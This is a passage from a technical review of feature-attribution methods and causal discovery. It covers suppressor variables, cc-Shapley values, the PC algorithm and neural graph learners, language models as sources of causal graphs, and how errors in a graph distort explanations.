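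They give a more realistic example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject a sound model after seeing age near the top of the explanation, and a scientist might mistakenly report age as a new risk factor.

Haufe and colleagues therefore want explanation methods to have the statistical association property, which means that a method gives a feature more importance than chance would produce only if the feature is associated with the label. They consider this property necessary for the usual purposes of explanation, but not sufficient. A confounded feature, such as personnel in the factory, is associated with the label without affecting it. The difference between confounding and suppression matters in practice. *Feature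 salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) points out that unstable confounding can make a model fail on new data, whereas suppression often improves its predictions.

The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. A hiring model may give weight to sex because sex predicts job performance in the training data, or because doing so removes a sex-related distortion from another feature, such as a test score. Haufe and colleagues argue that an auditor needs to know which, and this is a good point about fairness. But either use violates a rule that forbids sex as an input, and a marginal method detects both.

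### Linear weights and popular methods

Concern about suppressors arose in brain research, where scientists often read the weights of linear models as a map of brain activity. In 2014, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that different goals require different analyses. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue, for instance, needs to know where a brain function originates. A sensor that only helps cancel noise can improve a prediction without showing where the function originates.

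A two-feature example shows why the weights can mislead. Let x₁ = y + η and x₂ = η, where y is the label and η is noise unrelated to it. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers y perfectly with weights of 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important, although x₂ alone predicts y no better than chance. The 2014 paper's pattern approach replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. Here the output is y, which is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ gets zero.

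Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods do in a slightly more general case. The label is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is the label plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and the second is pure noise with standard deviation s₂. The two noises have correlation c. In the best linear model, the weights satisfy

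w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's. Wilming and colleagues warn that a reader might take such a feature to be more than twice as important. But the ratio depends partly on the features' units. If both features are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the ratio becomes 0.8 × 3/√10, or about 0.76, and in this two-feature case it can never reach 1.

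SHAP assigns importance to the suppressor, x₂, whether it uses marginal or conditional expectations. LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled) do too. With conditional expectations, x₂ receives credit even though knowing it alone does not change the expected prediction, because a Shapley value also counts x₂'s contribution when it is added after x₁, and x₂ is informative once x₁ is known.

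A common way to test explanations is to remove the features they rank highly and see whether the model gets worse. Removing a suppressor makes the model worse, so an explanation that ranks suppressors highly passes the test. But the test cannot settle whether suppressors are important, because using it already means accepting that a feature is important if the model needs it.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that various methods failed to reject suppressors, but described their effect on explanations in real applications as hard to estimate. Real suppressors are unlikely to be completely unrelated to the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that when a suppressor carries a little information about the label, its correct importance is unclear, except that it should not be zero.

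### Why one feature at a time is not enough

The pattern approach gives suppressors zero because it relates each feature to the output separately. Some other measures do the same, such as one that averages the predictions for all cases that share a feature's value. The drawback is that they can miss interactions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X₁ × X₂. Knowing X₁ alone leaves Y equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the same is true of X₂. Together they determine Y completely. (The example does not work with the values 0 and 1, because learning that X₁ = 1 would then raise the expected value of Y from 1/4 to 1/2.)

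X₁ and the suppressor, breakfast, are both useless alone and informative in combination with other features, but X₁ affects the label, while breakfast affects only another feature. A method that considers features together therefore needs a way to distinguish the two cases, which Martin and Haufe argue generally requires causal knowledge.

### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe propose causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values. They treat the feature under study differently from the features already revealed, which they call the context. The analyst observes the feature under study but intervenes on the context. When the context is the set S, feature i adds

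E[Y | xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and the cc-Shapley value averages this quantity over all sets S with the usual Shapley weights.

To find what breakfast adds in the context of glucose, we suppose that an infusion has set every patient's glucose to 130. The reading then reveals nothing about diabetes or breakfast, so the probability of diabetes is 15 percent whatever the patient ate, and breakfast adds nothing. To find what glucose adds in the context of breakfast, we set breakfast instead. This gives the same probabilities as observing it, because nothing in the model causes breakfast. Glucose is therefore credited with the correction that breakfast makes possible.

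Here are the values for the patients with the smallest and largest breakfasts. The ordinary Shapley values use E[Y | S], so they also explain the label.

| Carbohydrates (glucose = 130) | Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Breakfast | 0.41 | 0 |
| 20 | Glucose | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 100 | Breakfast | −0.09 | 0 |
| 100 | Glucose | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The ordinary Shapley values attribute the suspicion of diabetes almost as much to the small breakfast as to glucose. They add up to 0.84, the increase in probability from 15 to 99 percent, while the cc-Shapley values add up to only 0.44. Martin and Haufe accept that cc-Shapley values need not add up to the full change in probability, which is a consequence of treating the feature and its context differently.

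A feature's cc-Shapley value is exactly zero if the causal graph implies that the feature is independent of the label. Observing a collider can create a new association, but intervening on it cannot, because intervening only removes arrows from the graph. If the data are also faithful to the graph, as FCI assumes, cc-Shapley values have the statistical association property.

When Y = X₁ × X₂ and both features equal 1, each gets a cc-Shapley value of 1/2, although neither is associated with Y on its own. The faithfulness condition fails here because X₁ causes Y but is independent of it, so cc-Shapley values violate the statistical association property. The violation is justified, because the property, taken literally, would rule out credit for a pure interaction, which a geneticist might hope to discover. Exact independence is probably rare, since X₁ becomes associated with Y as soon as one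 value of X₂ is more common than the other.

Do-Shapley values, which intervene on the feature as well as the context, would not help in the diabetes example. They would give both breakfast and glucose zero, because neither causes diabetes in the simulation. Causal Shapley values, which explain the model's output, still assign negative credit to a large breakfast.

Because cc-Shapley values are computed by observing the feature under study, they include associations that are not causal. Glucose gets credit because it is a symptom of diabetes, and a confounded feature can get credit too. In the table of 100 factory batches, a large crew has a cc-Shapley value of 30 units of energy, the average of 60 and 0. Observing the large crew first raises the expected consumption from 200 to 260, and observing it after someone has set the batch size adds nothing. The method removes collider bias, but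 someone looking for a way to save energy could still be misled.

### Tests on simulated and protein data

Martin and Haufe also simulated a case in which the feature is a real cause. Body mass index raises the risk of diabetes and also directly raises blood glucose. For some glucose readings, the ordinary method made a high body mass index look protective, because it helped to explain the reading. Intervening on glucose removed this negative association. Collider bias can therefore reverse the apparent effect of a real cause, as well as make a feature unrelated to the label look important.

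In a broader test, they generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features and a label. For each, they estimated the regression coefficient of X₁ in three ways: on its own, with X₂ observed, and with X₂ set by intervention. When X₂ acted mostly as a collider between X₁ and the label, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its original value. Intervening on X₂ removed this distortion.

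They used an algorithm to infer the graphs from data instead of supplying them. The conditions were favorable because the simulated models were linear with non-Gaussian noise, the kind the algorithm is designed for. The comparison also uses the coefficient of X₁ alone as its reference. This is appropriate when X₂ is only a collider, but in other models the reference may reflect confounding.

Martin and Haufe also tested real data, using measurements of proteins in cells that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. They predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the others. Considered alone, higher levels of the protein PKC went with slightly higher PKA. The ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or even negative, while the cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association. PKC connects to PKA through several colliders in the accepted graph, so collider bias is a plausible explanation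 for the difference.

This does not show that the new values are correct, because nobody knows the true importance of PKC. Martin and Haufe fitted a causal model to the data using the accepted graph, then computed both kinds of value on 10,000 cases simulated from that model. If the graph is wrong, the simulated cases are wrong in the same way and cannot reveal the error. Martin and Haufe also left out three proteins whose connections were uncertain.

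Using cc-Shapley values requires a causal graph and the assumption that no hidden confounders affect the variables, which Martin and Haufe admit is usually an oversimplification. It also requires a great deal of computation, because each combination of a feature and a context needs two fitted models, and 20 features give more than ten million combinations. Faster approximations may be possible, but Martin and Haufe did not test any. The method is also unsuited to images, because a causal graph needs variables with a fixed meaning, and the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and grass in another.

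### How much depends on the question

Much of the disagreement disappears when someone specifies what the explanation should answer. For the diabetes model, the answers are not in dispute.

| Question | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing only the entry change the prediction? | Yes | Yes |
| Does changing it in the patient change the prediction? | No | Yes |
| Does changing it in the patient change whether they have diabetes? | No | No |
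| Is it associated with diabetes on its own? | No | Yes |
| Is it associated with diabetes once the other feature is known? | Yes | Yes |

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) generalize this point in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They regard an explanation as a statistic of a function. SHAP values summarize a complicated model in a few numbers, much as a mean summarizes a dataset. Such numbers are useful only if they clearly relate to a question people want answered. Attribution methods are supposed to show which features are "important", but they give such different results that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with the theory of computation, where several definitions of "computable" turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that they captured one idea.

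They expect people to misread even statistics that have a clear meaning. For example, scientists often mistake a p-value for the probability that there is no effect, when it is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. It would be surprising if users interpreted SHAP values more accurately.

Haufe and colleagues also want researchers to start by finding out what users need, then define the problem formally, and only then design and test a method. Their examples include a software developer who wants to remove unused inputs from a model. A suppressor should count as important for that purpose, so they accept crediting suppressors in some cases. They object that most methods come without a statement of which conclusions they support.

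The two groups disagree somewhat about testing. Haufe and colleagues give considerable weight to tests on artificial datasets where the correct answer is known. Bordt and colleagues reply that such benchmarks can show how a method behaves but generally not what its output means. Nobody would choose between the mean and the median by scoring them on sample datasets. Both positions seem reasonable, since a benchmark can show whether a method has the statistical association property but not whether a user should want that property.

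Choosing the label as the target does not determine whether breakfast is important, because the last two rows of the table both concern the label and give different answers for breakfast. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* makes the same distinction with its first two scores. Breakfast scores zero by itself and above zero when glucose is already available, while a feature with an exact copy in the data shows the reverse pattern.

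A clinic deciding which information to collect needs the second score. If it relied on cc-Shapley values instead, it might stop asking patients about breakfast and then misread their glucose. A scientist who only wants to know whether a feature is associated with the disease needs the first score, and can get it from the data without explaining any model. The case for cc-Shapley values is strongest when the scientist also cares about interactions and has a trustworthy graph.

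A better model would not remove the ambiguity either. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) distinguishes a feature's importance in the population from its importance for one fitted model. In its simulations with 60 features, the two were similar in size when the fitted model had the right form. But suppression is not caused by a poor fit, because even the best possible diabetes model uses the breakfast feature.

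The remaining disagreement is about what people understand when they read that a feature is important. Haufe and colleagues believe that most people take it to mean that the feature is associated with the label. Many of the business papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed treated attributions as evidence about the data, which suggests that this worry is justified. Someone explaining the model could instead tell the doctor that it uses breakfast to correct the glucose reading. To do so, they would have to know that breakfast raises glucose and does not cause diabetes, which they could not learn from the model's weights alone.

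## Whether the causal graph can be obtained

A doctor can look up in a textbook that breakfast raises glucose, but there may be no textbook that covers an unfamiliar gene or one lender's customer records. The arrows in the causal graph then have to come from data, from people who know the subject, or from a language model trained on what such people have written.

### What independence tests can settle

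With only two variables, independence tests cannot determine the direction of an arrow. If X and Y are correlated, the graphs X → Y and Y → X fit the records equally well, because P(X) · P(Y | X) and P(Y) · P(X | Y) both equal P(X, Y). A third variable sometimes helps. The following graphs all connect Y to both X and Z, with no arrow between X and Z.

| Graph | X and Z | X and Z with Y held fixed |
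|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Dependent | Independent |
| X ← Y ← Z | Dependent | Independent |
| X ← Y → Z | Dependent | Independent |
| X → Y ← Z | Independent | Dependent |

The first three graphs share a pattern of independences, and the collider in the last row has a different one. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, call two graphs Markov equivalent if every distribution that satisfies the independences implied by one also satisfies those implied by the other. Independence tests cannot distinguish between equivalent graphs, however many records there are. But intervening to set Y changes only Z in the first graph, only X in the second, and both in the third.

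Three variables allow 25 causal graphs. Each of the three pairs can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which makes 27 combinations, but two are excluded because they are cycles. The 25 graphs fall into 11 groups, and the graphs within a group imply the same independencies. Only four groups contain a single graph: the one without arrows and the three colliders. So even perfect independence tests would identify the exact graph in only 4 of the 25 cases.

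Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, which would take more than a century to check at a billion per second. Algorithms do not have to check every graph, however, and larger graphs often contain enough colliders to determine the direction of most arrows. Kugler and colleagues simulated random graphs with 50 variables and found that each had few equivalents. But a chain of 50 variables without colliders has 50 equivalent versions, one for each possible starting variable. On such chains, a search algorithm called FLOP found the right links but could only pick their directions at random.

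### How one wrong test spreads

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the best-known method based on independence tests. It resembles FCI but assumes there are no hidden common causes. It works in three steps.

1. Link every pair of variables and remove links with independence tests, as FCI does. For each removed link, record which variables the test held fixed.
2. Find every chain X – Y – Z in which X and Z have no link. If Y is not among the variables recorded for X and Z, make Y a collider.
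3. Give a remaining link a direction if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

Each step relies on the results of the one before, so an early mistake can affect several arrows. In a factory, for example, order size might determine batch size, which influences both the number of workers and energy use. This graph has no colliders, so the PC algorithm should return three links without directions.

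Now suppose batch size has a correlation of 0.3 with both the number of workers and energy use. The correlation between workers and energy is then only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With 200 batches, a standard test at the 5 percent level detects a correlation of 0.3 about 99 percent of the time, but one of 0.09 only about a quarter of the time. If the test misses the weaker correlation, PC treats workers and energy as independent even when batch size is not held fixed. Step 2 therefore makes batch size a collider, with arrows coming in from workers and energy. Step 3 then draws an arrow from batch size to order size, because the opposite direction would create another collider. All three arrows are backwards, even if every other test was correct.

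### When effects cancel

PC also relies on faithfulness, as FCI does, so effects that cancel can mislead it. Kugler and colleagues give an example in which the assumption is at risk:

X₁ = N₁

X₂ = X₁ + N₂

X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃

The noise terms N₁, N₂ and N₃ are independent and have variance 1. X₂ directly lowers X₃, but X₁ raises both. The covariance of X₂ and X₃ is 2 · Cov(X₁, X₂) − Var(X₂) = 2 − 2 = 0. If the noise is normally distributed, X₂ and X₃ are therefore independent despite the arrow between them. PC would leave out that arrow and make X₁ a collider, which reverses the other two arrows. In Kugler and colleagues' version, the noise is not normal, so X₂ and X₃ are uncorrelated but still dependent. A test for correlation would miss this dependence, which a more general test could detect.

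In a finite dataset, near-cancellations cause the same problem as exact ones. If the coefficient 2 becomes 2.1, the correlation between X₂ and X₃ is about 0.04, and a standard test on 1,000 records still misses it about three times in four. The usual defense of faithfulness, that an exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence if the coefficients could take any value, does not rule out these near-cancellations.

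Near-cancellations are also common with many variables. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and for each pair an analyst could hold fixed any of 256 sets of the other eight, giving 11,520 correlations. Reliable testing requires strong faithfulness, which means that every correlation the graph does not force to be zero is clearly different from zero. Uhler and colleagues studied this condition in 2013. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* that it fails for a large share of possible coefficients.

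Some systems also produce cancellations by design. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature in all weather, so indoor and outdoor temperatures look unrelated, even though cold weather does cool the room and the heating offsets it.

### Further assumptions and flattering simulations

Some methods can distinguish X → Y from Y → X by assuming more about how causes act. LiNGAM, for example, assumes that effects are linear and that the noise is not normally distributed. If X causes Y, the error left after the best linear prediction of Y from X is independent of X, but the error left after predicting X from Y still depends on Y. With normal noise, each error is independent of the predictor, so the method cannot tell the two directions apart.

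Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, list several other assumptions that would determine the whole graph, such as equal noise variances in a linear system with normal noise, but point out that these are hard to verify. Even correct assumptions do not guarantee good results on limited data. In Kugler and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 records, a version of LiNGAM whose assumptions held still did worse than FLOP on random graphs.

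Researchers usually test discovery methods on simulated data because they know the true graph. But simulations can make the task too easy. Suppose X₂ = X₁ + N₂ and X₃ = X₂ + N₃, where X₁ and the independent noise terms N₂ and N₃ each have variance 1. The three variables then have variances of 1, 2 and 3, so sorting them by variance reveals the causal order. Kugler and colleagues describe an algorithm that exploits this pattern, which researchers have found in many common benchmarks. Sorting by variance is unreliable on real data because variance depends on the units. For example, recording energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours multiplies its variance by a million. Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *CausalProfiler* that a few hand-picked simulations can overstate a method's performance by matching its assumptions.

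### Networks that learn to find graphs

The best results so far come from neural networks that learn to infer causal graphs from many simulated datasets. Blöbaum and colleagues' network, FoundCause, takes a table of data and returns a probability for every possible arrow in the graph, along with the probability that each pair of variables shares a hidden cause.

They tested it on 14 real and partly simulated datasets with up to 46 variables, using the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of returned arrows that are correct, with recall, the share of true arrows that the method returns:

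F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

FoundCause had the highest average F1, 0.531, against 0.516 for the best older method, but it was best on only 3 of the 14 datasets. Its lead was larger on 102 real pairs of variables in which one causes the other. It got the direction right for 76.5 percent of them, compared with 67.6 percent for the next-best method. FoundCause's accuracy clearly beats guessing, but if each direction in a graph with ten arrows were right with a probability of 0.765, independently of the rest, all ten would be right only about 7 percent of the time.

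Much of the network's success depends on already known statistical clues. It receives 45 statistics for each pair of variables, including correlations and measures of asymmetry. When Blöbaum and colleagues retrained it without these statistics, F1 dropped from 0.531 to 0.169.

Hidden causes remain much harder to find. Blöbaum and colleagues removed 15 percent of the variables from each of the 14 datasets and tested whether the network could identify pairs that shared a removed cause. Its F1 was 0.087, compared with 0.064 for FCI. Even on simulations like those it was trained on, its F1 was only 0.299. Such low scores are a serious problem for explanation, because a hidden cause can make a feature seem worth changing even when changing it would not affect the outcome.

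*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares FoundCause with 17 other methods. It tests them on 1,000 systems with randomly varied graphs and equations, 100 simulations of everyday processes such as loan decisions or bus traffic, 100 simulations based on scientific formulas, and 13 tables of real data with published graphs. Here are the F1 scores of three pretrained networks on data without interventions.

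| Method | Random systems | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas | Real tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

FoundCause was clearly the best on the simulated systems but scored about two-thirds lower on the real tables. PC scored between 0.22 and 0.33 on the simulations. A control that put the variables in random order and regressed each on the earlier ones scored between 0.20 and 0.28. This was as high as some of the established methods, but the control also returned many more wrong arrows.

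The networks may do worse on real data because the simulated systems resemble those in their training data, a concern that Li and colleagues raise themselves. Errors in the published graphs for the real tables, which nobody has independently verified, could also explain the drop. FoundCause did much better on Blöbaum and colleagues' own benchmarks, which overlap only partly with these tables. An analyst with a new dataset has no good way to know which result to expect.

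Collecting more records of the same kind would probably not solve the problem. In simulations with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 score rose from 0.43 with 100 records to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. Adding variables usually reduced accuracy. FoundCause's F1 fell from 0.67 with 10 variables to 0.56 with 100, and the F1 of AVICI, another pretrained network, fell to 0.16.

### A test on company records

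Jonnalagedda and colleagues examined a real dataset covering 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. It records 71 types of action, such as changes of personnel, and 11 financial items, such as revenue. Three annotators judged which actions directly affect which items. Excluding the uncertain cases left 222 action-item pairs judged to have a direct effect and 429 judged not to.

Jonnalagedda and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked an item that an action directly affects above one that it does not, so guessing would score 0.5. Six discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700, even though they used the annotators' labels to choose the best settings for each method. Simple correlations between actions and later financial results scored 0.824.

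Several properties of the data help explain why discovery was difficult. Most actions were too rare, since detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation 80 percent of the time would take about 750 occurrences, and 40 of the 71 actions had fewer. Companies also tended to take several actions in the same quarter, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The typical action coincided with another 89 percent of the time. A few extreme records dominated some of the financial items, and five of the items behaved almost like random walks.

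These results do not show that correlation is a better guide to causes. Some financial items had many more direct labels than others, and a score based only on how often the annotators linked an item to other actions reached 0.860 without any company data. When Jonnalagedda and colleagues corrected for this imbalance, correlation scored 0.643 and the best discovery method 0.579, a difference within the margin of error. They also had to run some methods in restricted forms because the full versions required too much computation.

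Another test used the annotators' graph to choose which variables to hold fixed. With those variables fixed, an action should be unrelated to any item it does not directly affect. But 64 to 83 percent of the associations that should have disappeared remained. The graph may be missing some arrows, there may be hidden causes, or the statistical tests may be too crude. The data do not determine which explanation is right, so how well expert judgments can check a discovery method depends on how good those judgments are.

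### How far experts agree

The three annotators followed written instructions and did not see the company data. All three agreed on 347 of the 429 pairs without a direct effect, but on only 95 of the 222 pairs with one. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' labels record whether an accounting mechanism is plausible, not whether anyone has observed the effect.

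Experts also disagreed substantially about a causal graph for Alzheimer's disease, according to Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. Five experts considered 11 variables, including age, education and brain volume. The final graph kept every arrow that at least two experts agreed on, so it may contain arrows that the other three left out.

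Evidence from a larger group is less direct. *Let's DAG in* describes how 174 research teams analyzed the same two datasets. Their estimated effects varied widely and sometimes had opposite signs, partly because the teams included different variables in their models. The paper suggests that drawing a graph first would make such choices clearer. A graph would show where the teams disagreed but would not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

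Most published graphs give readers little basis for judging them. Tennant, Murray and colleagues, in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using such graphs. Only 144 made a graph available. The typical graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows, and only eight articles cited support for any arrow. None reported checking the graph against the data, which can be done by testing the independences the graph implies.

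Practice seems little better in leading journals. Deng and Du (2026) examined 72 graphs from four major medical journals in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*. Researchers cited published evidence for the arrows in 11 of the graphs and reported consulting experts for 11. In 39 cases, the analysis did not match the graph. Of these analyses, 19 did not fully adjust for the confounders in the graph, 23 adjusted for variables that the graph did not call for, and some did both. A poorly reported graph may still be correct, but readers cannot tell how carefully it was made.

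Tennant and colleagues recommend drawing an arrow between two variables unless there is a good reason to leave it out, because a missing arrow means that the effect is exactly zero, while an arrow allows for an effect of any size. This advice is sound, but experts who are unsure about many arrows end up with a dense graph that implies few independences, so the data can rarely show that it is wrong.

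Asking experts better questions may help researchers obtain the causal graph. *DoWhy* (2021) notes that experts often struggle to decide which variables to include, and sometimes confuse correlation with causation or do not understand the system well enough. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* found little information on how researchers should consult experts.

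One option is to ask experts for the causal order of two variables instead of whether one directly affects the other. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) models both kinds of answer. Whether education directly affects salary, for example, depends on which other variables are in the graph. If the graph includes seniority and every other variable through which education affects salary, there is no direct arrow between the two. Education still comes before salary in the causal order, so an expert can give the order without considering every other variable.

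In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) run eight discovery algorithms on the data and consult an expert when the algorithms disagree about a link or its direction. On clean data, their method had a significantly higher F1 than the PC algorithm in 18 of 26 settings. They also found that an expert helps only if the expert's answers are better than chance. However, their expert was simulated and gave correct answers at a fixed rate, while real experts may all make the same mistake because they learned from the same literature.

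### Language models as experts

It is easy to ask a language model thousands of questions about cause and effect. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, tested 12 open-weight models on six published graphs. For each ordered pair of variables, they asked whether the first directly causes the second, using five prompt styles and about 2.5 million questions in all.

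The models found many true arrows but also added many false ones. They answered yes for 40.0 percent of the pairs in which the first variable affects the second only through other variables, 36.0 percent of those in which the arrow runs the other way, and 28.2 percent of the remaining pairs without an arrow. The models therefore seem to detect that two variables are related more reliably than they identify how they are related.

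False arrows are especially damaging in large graphs, where most pairs of variables have no arrow. The largest graph had 186 variables, and so 34,410 ordered pairs. The models found almost half of its arrows on average, but fewer than 2 percent of the arrows they proposed were correct, for an average F1 of 0.031. The coded names and technical descriptions of this graph's variables also made the task difficult.

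The models' stated confidence did little to identify their errors. When a model wrongly called an indirect cause direct, it usually gave at least 80 percent confidence. Agreement across prompts was a better indicator of which arrows were correct. For the larger models, keeping only the arrows supported by at least four of the five prompts raised precision from 0.250 to 0.331, but also removed enough true arrows that F1 barely changed.

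Kumar and colleagues also tried asking a single question with three possible answers: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no direct arrow. This did not consistently help. Llama-3.3-70B found 80 percent of the true arrows instead of 8 percent, but added so many false ones that its graph was further from the published one than before.

Some of these errors may come from the reference graphs. Whoever drew each graph chose how much detail to include, and another expert might have drawn a direct arrow in place of an intermediate step. Kumar and colleagues also tested no model larger than 72 billion parameters and none of the leading closed models, so their findings do not show how well the strongest current models can do.

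A high score can also mislead, because the model may have memorized a well-known graph from its training data. Srivastava and colleagues gave language models the name of a benchmark and a list of its variables, then asked for the graph's arrows. The answers were perfect for three small benchmarks that have been public for decades, but the F1 score was zero for four graphs from recent papers.

This suggests memorization but does not prove it. A model with ordinary medical knowledge could work out that smoking causes lung cancer, which is an arrow in one of the old benchmarks. The zeros may also understate what a language model can recover, because another way of questioning one gave an F1 of 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. The same method scored 0.93 on Asia, an old benchmark of similar size. The gap between these scores probably reflects a mix of memorization, easier medical facts in Asia,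 and the experts' disagreement about the Alzheimer's graph.

Combining a language model with data worked better than using either alone. When Srivastava and colleagues gave PC the model's graph as a starting point, the F1 on the Alzheimer's graph rose to 0.67. This approach is reasonable because the data can correct some of the model's errors. A language model still cannot supply facts that nobody has written down, such as how the managers of a particular factory assign their crews.

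### Where a graph is within reach

An analyst is most likely to obtain a trustworthy graph when there are few variables. Five variables form only ten pairs, so experts can discuss each one, look for evidence and consider which common causes might be missing. With twenty variables, they would have to do this for 190 pairs.

Knowing the order in which the variables arise can make much of the graph unnecessary. If there are also no hidden confounders, we can estimate the effect of X on a later outcome Y by adjusting for everything that comes before X, as with batch size in the factory example. We do not need to know which of these earlier variables affect one another. If we can do this for every feature, do-Shapley values are identifiable too, by Witter and colleagues' result.

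The condition that there are no hidden confounders is essential, because if there are any, an earlier variable may be a collider, and adjusting for it can create a false association. Adjustment also becomes harder as the number of earlier variables grows, because fewer records share the same values on all of them. An analyst then has to rely on a statistical model to estimate results for the missing combinations.

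Experiments can settle questions that no amount of observation can. For example, setting Y and watching X and Z would distinguish the three equivalent graphs described above. A factory manager who wants to know whether crew size affects energy use can assign crew sizes at random for a month, without knowing the rest of the graph. Random assignment removes the influence of both recorded and hidden confounders.

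Including some experimental records in a dataset has had more modest benefits. Li and colleagues replaced 200 of 1,000 ordinary records with records from interventions. On the systems based on scientific formulas, this raised TabCausal's F1 from 0.47 to 0.53, while another method got worse. The interventions were spread across different variables, so the records provided limited evidence about each. Experiments are also often impossible, since researchers can't assign people an age or a childhood illness.

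A method would show convincing progress if it inferred the causal graph of a real system with dozens of variables, using settings chosen in advance, and then correctly predicted the results of experiments that nobody had yet run. This test would not depend on an expert's graph being right, and a language model could not pass it by recalling a published answer. To test graphs drawn by people, researchers could have several groups of experts independently draw graphs of the same variables, then check whether the graphs imply the same effects.

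## What errors in the graph do to the explanation

Two groups of experts could draw different graphs that fit the data equally well and then explain the same prediction differently. In the earlier example, the model is f = x₂, both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and x₁ = x₂ = 1. If x₁ causes x₂, the causal Shapley values, which average what each feature adds when someone sets it in the world, are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂.

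If x₂ causes x₁ instead, setting x₁ to 1 leaves x₂ at its average of 0. x₁ then adds nothing in either order, and x₂ gets the full 1. The result is the same if the features correlate only because of a hidden confounder. If an arrow from x₁ to x₂ carries an amount a of the correlation and a hidden confounder supplies the rest, setting x₁ to 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to a. x₁ adds a if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets a/2.

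| How the features are related | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ | Rise in the expected prediction if x₁ goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only a hidden confounder links them | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ causes x₂, and a hidden confounder affects both | a/2 | 1 − a/2 | a |

The features have the same joint distribution in every row, so more records of the same kind cannot show which row is correct, but background knowledge sometimes can. *Causal Shapley Values* suggests a model of bike rentals in which x₁ is the season and x₂ the temperature, and a model of hotel occupancy in which x₁ is the temperature and x₂ the season. Season affects temperature, so the arrow runs from x₁ to x₂ in the first model and from x₂ to x₁ in the second.

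Asymmetric Shapley values vary even more. They give x₁ a value of 0.8 if it causes x₂ and 0 if x₂ causes it, which reverses the ranking. Marginal and conditional values don't change from row to row, but only because their calculation doesn't use the direction of the arrow.

### Damaging a known graph

Michiels and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by introducing them into a correct graph. They simulated gene activity in developing cells and scored how well their method, causal integrated gradients, found the transcription factors that drive development. The method scored 97.8 with the correct graph. They then removed, reversed or added arrows among the genes that drive development, with the number of changes equal to 25, 50 or 75 percent of the original arrows among those genes.

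| Damage | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| Arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

The same damage among background genes, which play no part in development, never brought the score below 96. An analyst with limited time should therefore first check the arrows on the paths from the features of interest to the outcome.

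Added arrows did little harm because the fitted equations could give them a weight close to zero. This supports Tennant and colleagues' advice to draw an arrow when in doubt, but only if the graph includes all common causes. If only a hidden confounder links x₁ and x₂, an analyst who draws an arrow from x₁ to x₂ will estimate its weight as 0.8 and wrongly give x₁ a value of 0.4.

Missing variables also caused large errors. In another simulation, Michiels and colleagues compared the indirect effects from their fitted equations with those from the true equations. The typical error was about 29 percent when the graph included all of a feature's direct causes, and 74 to 79 percent when it left out one of two direct causes.

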